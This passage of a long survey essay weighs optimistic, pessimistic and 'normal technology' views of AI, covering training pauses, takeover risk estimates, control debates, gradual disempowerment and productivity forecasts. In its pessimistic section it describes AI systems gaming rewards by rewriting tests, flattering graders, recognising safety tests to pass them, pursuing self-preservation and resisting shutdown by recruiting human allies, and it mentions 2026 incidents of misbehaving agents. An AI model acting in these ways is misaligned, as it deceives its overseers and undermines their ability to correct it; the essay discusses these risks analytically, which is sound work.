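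|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week waiting period would delay AI progress by only a few days because it stops only the large training run. Researchers keep looking for better methods during the wait, so the run starts later but uses what they have learned. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The figures for the waiting periods assume that they stay in force while AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, and all of the estimates are very uncertain.

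Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two, if companies used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Three days is less than 1% of a year, and five months is less than half of one. By that standard, Anthropic's voluntary steps do little directly, and the law he recommends would need to go further. The steps may still matter as practice or as an example. Lifland supports waiting periods partly because companies would learn how to carry them out, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland believes reducing the risk that far would probably also take an international agreement.

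The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. He supposes that it would take six more generations for AI to escape control and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, which would give a total delay of 84 days. Lifland's estimate of two to four weeks is even lower, presumably because research with older models would continue.

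### Should one company stop alone?

Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company gets there first. Stopping alone would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

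The arithmetic is correct, but any company can use it to justify racing. If each of three companies believes it would do better than the other two, all three will keep racing, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. Buterin raises the same objection to plan C. Amodei says his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that others follow, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

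Dearnaley's calculation also assumes that a company that stops will never start again. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposes that a company should stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The company would then risk losing some months of its lead rather than the whole race. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving admits that companies seldom act on such evidence.

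Outsiders also need to know whether a pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. Amodei wants evaluators inside every company, and they could check whether a pause was real.

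### Predictions and conditions

"AI will go well" is a prediction. "AI will go well if we adopt safeguards" is a conditional prediction, and someone can believe it while expecting AI to go badly. To get from the second to the first, we also need to know how likely people are to adopt the safeguards, and what will happen if they don't:

P(good) = P(adopted) × P(good, if adopted) + P(not adopted) × P(good, if not adopted)

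Suppose two people, Maya and Leon, both think AI has a 90% chance of turning out well if governments adopt a particular set of safeguards, and a 40% chance if they don't. Maya thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will adopt them, while Leon thinks the chance is 10%.

- Maya: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 80%
- Leon: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.09 + 0.36 = 45%

Maya expects a good outcome and Leon expects a bad one, although they agree completely about the technology and what the safeguards would do. If the safeguards became law tomorrow, both would put the chance of a good outcome at 90%. A lower word error rate or a better benchmark score would therefore not settle their argument.

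They also have the same reason to campaign for safeguards. If the safeguards cause the whole gap between 40% and 90%, then raising the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 points on either view. But governments that adopt strict safeguards may also be more careful in other ways, and some of the gap would then come from that care rather than from the safeguards.

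Real disagreements are more complicated because people mean different things by "safeguards". Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Lifland proposes many years of slowdown. Sacks might reverse the two conditional figures if the safeguard were an approval process, since he thinks overregulation could give China the lead. Andreessen's optimism also depends on governments mostly not interfering.

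The evidence on US adoption of safeguards in 2026 is mixed. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside his company. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. However, a White House accord has recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that states have led on regulation so far and that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

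### Is it still optimism?

Believing that AI would go well if people did the right things does not by itself make someone an optimist, because nearly everyone can agree with that, including most of the people optimists argue with. Lifland thinks the risk could become very small after many years of slowdown, and even Yudkowsky could accept that superintelligence would be less frightening if nobody built it before learning how to control it.

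But ordinary optimism has conditions too. A passenger who expects to land safely assumes that mechanics have inspected the plane and that the pilot is sober. She is still an optimist because she believes both are true. Similarly, someone who relies on safeguards is an optimist if she also thinks people are likely enough to adopt them. Maya meets this condition, but Leon doesn't. Danaher's agency-based optimism goes further, since he thinks believing in success can make people more likely to act.

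Amodei is still hard to classify. Dearnaley reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15 to 25%. He may expect a good outcome on balance, but by the definition used here, anyone who finds a one-in-five chance of catastrophe unacceptable is a pessimist. Some of the confusion comes from the word "optimist." Häggström observes that writers on technology often call people optimistic for expecting rapid development, whereas he uses the word for the hope that dangerous AI will take longer to arrive.

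Conditional optimism can also become impossible to refute. If AI turns out badly, optimists can always say that society made the wrong choices. To avoid this, they have to say in advance which safeguards would be enough, who must adopt them and by when. Altman's "good governance" is far too vague. Anyone can check whether a law includes Amodei's waiting period, but his larger claim, that the right choices would make the risk very small, is not definite enough to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

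## The pessimistic case: why greater ability may bring greater danger

Many people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, give the same argument for how it could cause harm without anyone intending it. Training rewards a system for its results without determining what it aims for, and more capable systems pursue whatever aims they have more effectively. If people's first attempt to oversee a system cleverer than themselves goes wrong, they may not get a second, and competition discourages them from taking enough care over the first.

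Other pessimists expect people to stay in control of AI, but doubt that most people will share in that control. Evidence that AI can be controlled does little to reassure them, and may even worry them more.

### Training rewards results

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make the bleakest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that the makers of superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, because engineers grow these systems instead of designing them. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. One result was a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution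 selected for would not have predicted the sweeteners, and Yudkowsky and Soares think we are just as badly placed to predict what an AI system will pursue after training.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio gives an explanation based on how the systems are trained. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The finished system behaves as if it were pursuing what training rewarded. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this behaviour, without claiming that the system is conscious.

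Suppose a company trains an agent to repair faulty software and rewards it whenever the program passes a set of tests. One version of the agent always attempts an honest repair and passes 70% of the time. Another repairs the easy faults but rewrites the tests when a fault is hard, and passes 95% of the time. If the graders never notice the rewriting, training will favour the version that rewrites tests.

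Human graders have the same weakness. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people rate highly. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that Christiano and Hinton now regard it as a stopgap, because a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. Bengio gives the everyday example of flattery, which people often rate higher than the truth.

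Word error rate penalizes a transcript equally for missing "noon" or "the", although missing "noon" usually loses more meaning. This is a fairly harmless example of the gap between a score and its purpose, since developers can look for a better score.

### Why ability would make it worse

Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well may pursue them without being asked. Bengio calls these instrumental goals, while Hinton talks of subgoals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of a moderately intelligent AI that is asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people.

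Hinton adds that a really smart AI would realise its users didn't mean that. This rules out the crudest stories, in which a machine destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally. But a system can understand what people want and still do something else, just as a tax cheat may understand a rule's purpose better than the inspector does and still break it. Hinton would feel safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were our well-being, but he says its main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal it has been given.

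According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for serious danger: a misaligned goal, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let the system act. A translation program that only returns text lacks at least the last two. AI systems gain ability as the technology improves, and companies give them room to act by connecting agents to the internet. If abilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, Bengio thinks it "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through our defences. They might not have to defeat security software, since they could persuade a person to help.

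### Why there might be no second attempt

LeCun compares making AI safe to making jet engines safe, where engineers could learn from engines that failed. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. Tests on weaker systems may not show how a stronger one will behave, because a weak system can't overpower anyone, whatever its aims. Hinton compares a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

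Safety tests also become less informative if a system can recognise them. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. In a hypothetical example, a model with good aims passes a test 99% of the time, while a model with bad aims that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass is then about five times as likely from the model with good aims. If the model with bad aims learns to recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely from the model with good aims, so it is almost no evidence of good aims.

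Christiano also doubts that governments could easily intervene once things had gone wrong. An AI system resisting a shutdown might recruit human allies, and the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the company or the government.

Competition makes these dangers harder to avoid. Christiano describes a "race to the bottom", in which each developer reasons that someone else will go ahead if it doesn't. He particularly fears that the US might decide further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio accepted that the companies are racing but rejected their claim that they can't slow down. He added that nobody should count on them to do so.

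### Four warnings compared

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In his definition, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and said it would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed development sharply.

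In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says the risk of a takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path. If only a superintelligent system could take over, these full-speed figures imply that he thinks superintelligence would lead to a takeover well over 30% of the time.

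Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, though he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

Hinton, Bengio, and Yudkowsky and Soares share much of his reasoning but differ on the odds and the remedy:

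| | How likely is disaster? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Ban its development worldwide and monitor advanced chips |
| Christiano | About 10% for a takeover within a year; about even within three years at full speed | Stop improving training algorithms until companies can protect them from theft, and prepare to slow down further |
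| Hinton | "A significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity | Slow development and have independent evaluators test models |
| Bengio | Almost certain that AI gets through our defences if abilities grow and alignment stays unsolved | License developers, require proof of safety and insurance, and build AI that is safe by design |

These estimates are hard to compare. Bengio's assumes that nobody solves alignment, while Yudkowsky and Soares's assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. A takeover, as Christiano defines it, also would not necessarily kill everyone, though he thinks it would end human self-determination.

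Hinton's "significant chance" comes from an interview in Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. He had earlier estimated 10 to 20%, according to Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026). The Greek site also reports that he proposes giving AI something like maternal instincts, because he doubts that people can keep it under control. A baby has considerable influence over its more intelligent mother only because she cares about it. Nobody yet knows how to train that kind of care into a machine and check that it is there.

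Proposed remedies differ even more than estimates of the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares would put anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 under international monitoring. Christiano wants a pause in work on algorithms because thieves could copy the results, and developers who then slowed down for safety would fall behind. He thinks fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. In September, Hinton compared good regulation to a steering wheel rather than brakes, although by November he also wanted to slow everything down.

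Bengio is the most hopeful of them about a technical solution. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that stays under human control. In an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he says he has never been more confident that we are on a path to such AI. In it he also calls any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, so he remains a pessimist in the sense used here.

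### What the successes mean on this view

For these pessimists, the four achievements are partly bad news because they showed that engineers could get impressive results without understanding what training had produced. That encouraged companies to build larger systems in the same way. Some of this influence was direct. Hinton and two of his students won an image classification contest in 2012 with a neural network, and much of the field then adopted their approach. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's chatbots and agents, and tested it mainly on translation.

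On the pessimists' view, the rest of AI's record supports neither side. A speech recogniser can't resist correction, so both optimists and pessimists would expect it to produce harmless transcripts for years. An autonomous car acts in the world, but its software plans little beyond the journey.

On this reading, success is bad news and good behaviour is neutral, so it is hard to see what would count as good news. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are not neutral observers, since their critics say their work will destroy the world, but the complaint is fair when pessimists treat every success as confirmation of their view.

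Bengio's version is easier to test. He expects misbehaviour to become more severe as abilities grow, unless companies change how they train their models. Milder incidents from stronger models would be evidence against this. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 support his view, at least over the view that ordinary training would have removed such behaviour by now.

Christiano's recent change of view rests partly on different evidence. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding by the evaluator METR about the pace of progress at Anthropic. Both are reasons to expect superintelligence sooner, but they don't show what goals such a system would pursue.

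### The reply that AI is easy to control

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes quotes its main passages in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that most children grow up reasonably kind even though parents can shape a child's brain only from outside, through rewards, punishments and example, while developers can adjust every connection in a neural network directly. Developers can also reset the network's memory, repeat an experiment as often as they like and keep the changes that work best.

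Belrose and Pope think training would also remove hidden plots. If part of a network were planning to kill its users, training would tend to repurpose that part for something that improved the score. They expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

Direct adjustment is an advantage, and it helps explain why a company can make a chatbot polite. But it works best against aims that don't raise the score. The software agent's habit of rewriting tests raised its score, so the same adjustments would strengthen the habit. To correct it, developers would first have to notice the cheating, which becomes harder as the work becomes too complicated for them to check.

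In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, his reply to the essay, Soares agreed that access to a network's internal numbers is a reason for hope. But he said there was a huge gap between having the numbers and understanding them, and that research was closing it slowly. Pope answered that this missed the point, because direct adjustment works even if the person using it has no idea how the network functions. He is right that developers can change a network's behaviour without understanding it, but they may need to understand it to find out whether the change goes deeper than the behaviour they tested.

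Byrnes raises two further problems. First, even if there is an easy way to control AI, some people won't use it, because they are careless, want a more independent machine or are curious about what would happen. Second, the essay relies on features of today's language models. A future system that kept learning while it worked, as people do, might no longer be the system its developers had tested. Belrose denies that the essay's argument depends on the current design, and says developers could include continued learning in their experiments.

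The plan to have each generation of AI control the next also requires every handover to go well. If each handover had a 95% chance of passing on good aims, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. That 95% might rise as the controlling systems became more capable, or fall as their successors became harder to check.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open, according to Lawfare's review: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The incidents of 2026 make a 1% estimate of the chance of doom look too confident, since agents misbehaved seriously even though their developers had all the access that Belrose and Pope describe. But people noticed the misbehavior, and the agents did not take over, so the incidents don't justify near certainty of doom either.

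### Gains captured by a few

If Belrose and Pope are right that AI reliably does what its owners want, much depends on who owns it. Easy control would remove the danger of losing control of AI, but it would also make AI more useful to anyone who wants to dominate others. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio listed the concentration of power as a separate threat from loss of control.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on history to dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better machines automatically lead firms to hire more people and pay them more. They argue that this happens only if a technology raises the value of an additional worker and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

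In a hypothetical packing hall, ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day. New machines then allow two attendants to pack the same number. Although output per worker has risen from 100 boxes to 500, a third attendant would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages to attract one.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that something similar happened in early industrial Britain, where output grew for decades while most workers' real wages hardly rose and their hours grew longer. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, when new industries created jobs, and unions and wider voting rights gave workers more power. Acemoglu and Johnson want companies to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Their proposals include strengthening unions, ending taxes that favour machines over employees, and breaking up the largest technology companies.

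One objection is that the descendants of those factory workers are far richer than anyone was in 1800, and that stopping the machines would have been a terrible mistake. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that the machines should not have been stopped, but reply that the gains spread because people fought for them, and that workers who died before then did not benefit. For AI, the objection also depends on workers keeping the bargaining power that let them win those fights.

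### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers, employees and customers. Factory workers, for example, could strike because the owners needed them. The paper examines what would happen without that need. A state that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens more easily than one that lives on their taxes, and a state whose revenue comes from AI might be in the same position.

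People could lose power to AI even if no AI plots against them. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because people are too slow. The company could then use its wealth to influence the ministry. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it, yet people end up with little say over any of these institutions and no practical way to regain it. Kulveit and his colleagues consider this outcome an existential catastrophe even if nobody ever loses control of a particular AI system.

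An optimist could answer that people would still own property and vote, and could have capable AI systems represent them. A retired person keeps her house although no employer needs her. A pessimist could reply that she relies on courts and governments to protect her property, and that they may do so less reliably once they no longer depend on people's work and cooperation. Some people also have no savings to live on. This part of the pessimistic case is the hardest to check against the four achievements, because each replaced some human work but left people necessary for nearly everything else.

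### Harm already being done

Some pessimists' concerns do not depend on either outcome. Matthew Butterick argues in *Domination* that AI could gravely damage politics, the economy, culture and emotional health, and that this is much more likely than annihilation. Critics of today's systems can already point to wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches and to translators who have lost work.

Defenders of the technology reply that these are ordinary faults that engineers and courts can correct, and that many more people benefit than are harmed. But the people who benefit are often not the ones who are harmed. A man jailed after a mistaken match gains little from the software being usually right. And engineers and courts may not correct a fault unless the people it harms have the money and influence to insist.

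## The case for slow and ordinary change

Amodei and Christiano disagree about whether AI will turn out well, but both think it could transform the world within a few years. A third group expects AI to change work and daily life about as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. If this group is right, neither abundance nor catastrophe is close, and people have time to notice and correct mistakes.

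### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide a technology's history into stages. Invention gives researchers new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion follows as people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

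An AI lab can release a better model every few months. A hospital that wants to use one may have to test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for errors and satisfy a regulator, and a better model shortens few of these steps. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan says the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new business models.

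A "normal" technology can still have large and harmful effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kapoor also expect AI to bring some of the same troubles as earlier technologies, such as inequality. They are fairly calm about control, and think people can keep AI as a tool without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They expect supervising it to take up a growing share of people's jobs.

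Narayanan and Kapoor use software as their main test case because AI is most capable there, programmers have adopted it quickly and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe the work as a sandwich: people decide what to build, build it, then deliver it to users. AI mostly shortens the building stage. If a ten-week project takes three weeks to decide, four to build and three to deliver, then even if AI cut the building time to nothing, the project would still take six weeks, and the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

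Some companies have attributed large layoffs to AI, including the payments company Block, which cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such explanations as "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts that have other causes. In a September note, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off.

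This is good evidence against the idea that a profession collapses as soon as AI can do its central task. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the argument holds only if deciding and delivering stay difficult for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't remove that difficulty, but most people who expect rapid change disagree.

### What economists calculate

Acemoglu, who doubts that workers will automatically share in the gains from AI, also doubts that the gains will be large. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates its effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. As long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, a result called Hulten's theorem reduces the problem to one multiplication:

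productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that it could do them or speed them up considerably. Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For these he takes an average saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%:

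0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over a whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

The 23% figure comes from research on computer vision, which includes image classification. The researchers found that for most of the visual tasks a machine could do, building and running the system would cost more than the labour it replaced. If the price of AI keeps falling as fast as Altman says, the share should rise a lot. But even if companies used AI for every exposed task, the formula would give only 2.9%. For it to give 10%, AI would have to cut costs by a quarter across 40% of the economy.

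Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework and estimates a gain of about 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's figure. The estimate is higher mainly because the Penn Wharton economists assume that AI reaches more occupations and changes them more. They count a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Even so, a 1.5% gain over a decade would fall far short of abundance.

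*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. This seems right. His formula counts savings on work that people already do, whereas a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be something new. Amodei's hopes for biology depend on that kind of gain. Acemoglu's estimate therefore doesn't refute him, though it gives a good reason to doubt that automating today's office work would bring abundance by itself.

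Other economists expect larger gains but think they will arrive late. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes the historian Paul David's comparison of computers with the electrification of factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts, and productivity hardly changed. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. American factories reached this point about forty years after the first power stations opened.

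Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that AI will follow a similar path, and that official statistics will make the early years look worse than they are. For example, a firm with 100 employees might produce 100 units a month. If it takes ten of them off production to redesign the business around AI, output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the redesign as output, even though it is a valuable investment. When the redesign is finished, the 100 employees produce 120 units a month, and measured productivity rises by a third. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

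So far the American economy has shown no such jump. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cited the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that growth had been average and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Like the unemployment rate that Messer cites, these figures count against predictions of an upheaval by 2026. They don't help much in choosing between Acemoglu, who expects small gains, and Brynjolfsson, who expects large but late ones, because both forecasts imply an ordinary economy at this stage. Nor do they refute Amodei's 2024 essay, whose timetable starts only when powerful AI arrives.

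### The record of earlier forecasts

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and sceptics often cite the failed predictions as a reason to discount today's. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser checked that argument for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by tracking down many of the original forecasts and reading them in context.

Muehlhauser (2016) found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of it deserves its reputation for overoptimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive scientific development in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

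Other famous examples are less well supported. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many errors, including giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. A majority therefore expected them by 2022, which was too early but not absurd.

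After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring orders for computers. So there was one period of wild optimism about human-level AI, followed by a long period of caution. That is a weaker reason to dismiss current forecasts than a false alarm every decade would be. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one much-used collection came from three groups of people, so the forecasts are far from independent.

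Specific forecasts have kept failing, including the dates for driverless cars that the roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks in a yearly scorecard. But pessimism about the technology has a mixed record too. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all funding for machine translation. The committee was right about the near future, but anyone who inferred that machines would never translate was wrong.

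In *How to Think About Progress*, the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Dan Weijers and the writer Stuart Whatley attribute premature forecasts to "horizon bias", the tendency to treat whatever experts can envisage as though it were near. A physicist's clear explanation of how a fusion power station would work makes one sound close, because it leaves out the engineering problems that nobody has met yet. Whatley and Agar (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Will Big AI save the world*, an essay for UnHerd. They describe "speculative futurism" as an increasingly lucrative business, and one of their examples is the Trump administration's assumption that a chatbot could do the work of tens of thousands of federal employees.

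The bias can mislead pessimists as easily as optimists, since an AI takeover described in detail may feel imminent for the same reason a cure for ageing does. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts that rest mainly on someone's ability to imagine the result. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that extends a measured trend, because the critic then needs a reason to think the trend will stop.

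### Faster progress inside the companies

The strongest evidence yet against slow change came in November 2026, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further within a year.

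The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that progress comes from both more computing power in training and better methods, and that AI has sped up only the improvement in methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total while computing power grows at its old pace.

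Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula implies that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers would then need to do nine times as much work to make discoveries three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

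One reply from Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is that faster invention doesn't mean faster diffusion. A model that arrives a year early still has to pass through the same hospitals, courts and procurement offices. In his September note, written before METR's report, Narayanan also argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Individual scientists have become more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who all rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas. METR's finding counts against this part of his argument, at least for AI research, because METR estimated how fast the models were improving, not just how busy the researchers were.

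The phrase "well-specified tasks" leaves more room for his argument. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that benchmark trends predict AI can finish 80% of the time with the length it managed in real work inside the AI companies. The benchmark figure was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the gap was growing.

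However, slow diffusion is no obstacle within the AI industry, where rapid adoption would matter most. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without persuading any customers first. Narayanan accepts that this could be an exception. In his July talk, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that even this would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. But METR's estimate makes the exception seem more likely than it did in 2025.

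Slow diffusion gives little protection against deliberate harm either. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against this danger they rely, much as Buterin does, on defences spread across society, which they call resilience. Slow diffusion also gives little protection against accidents, since the attack by OpenAI's agents didn't depend on any customer adopting them. *AI is not normal technology* argues more generally that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

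The case for ordinary change is therefore much stronger on jobs and economic growth than on control. Narayanan's recommendations partly reflect this. He thinks human bottlenecks are good because they give people chances to oversee the work, and he worries about a closed loop in which AI improves AI without those bottlenecks. He would rather governments regulate that loop than limit computing power.

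## Do high test scores carry over to everyday use? Speech recognition and image classification

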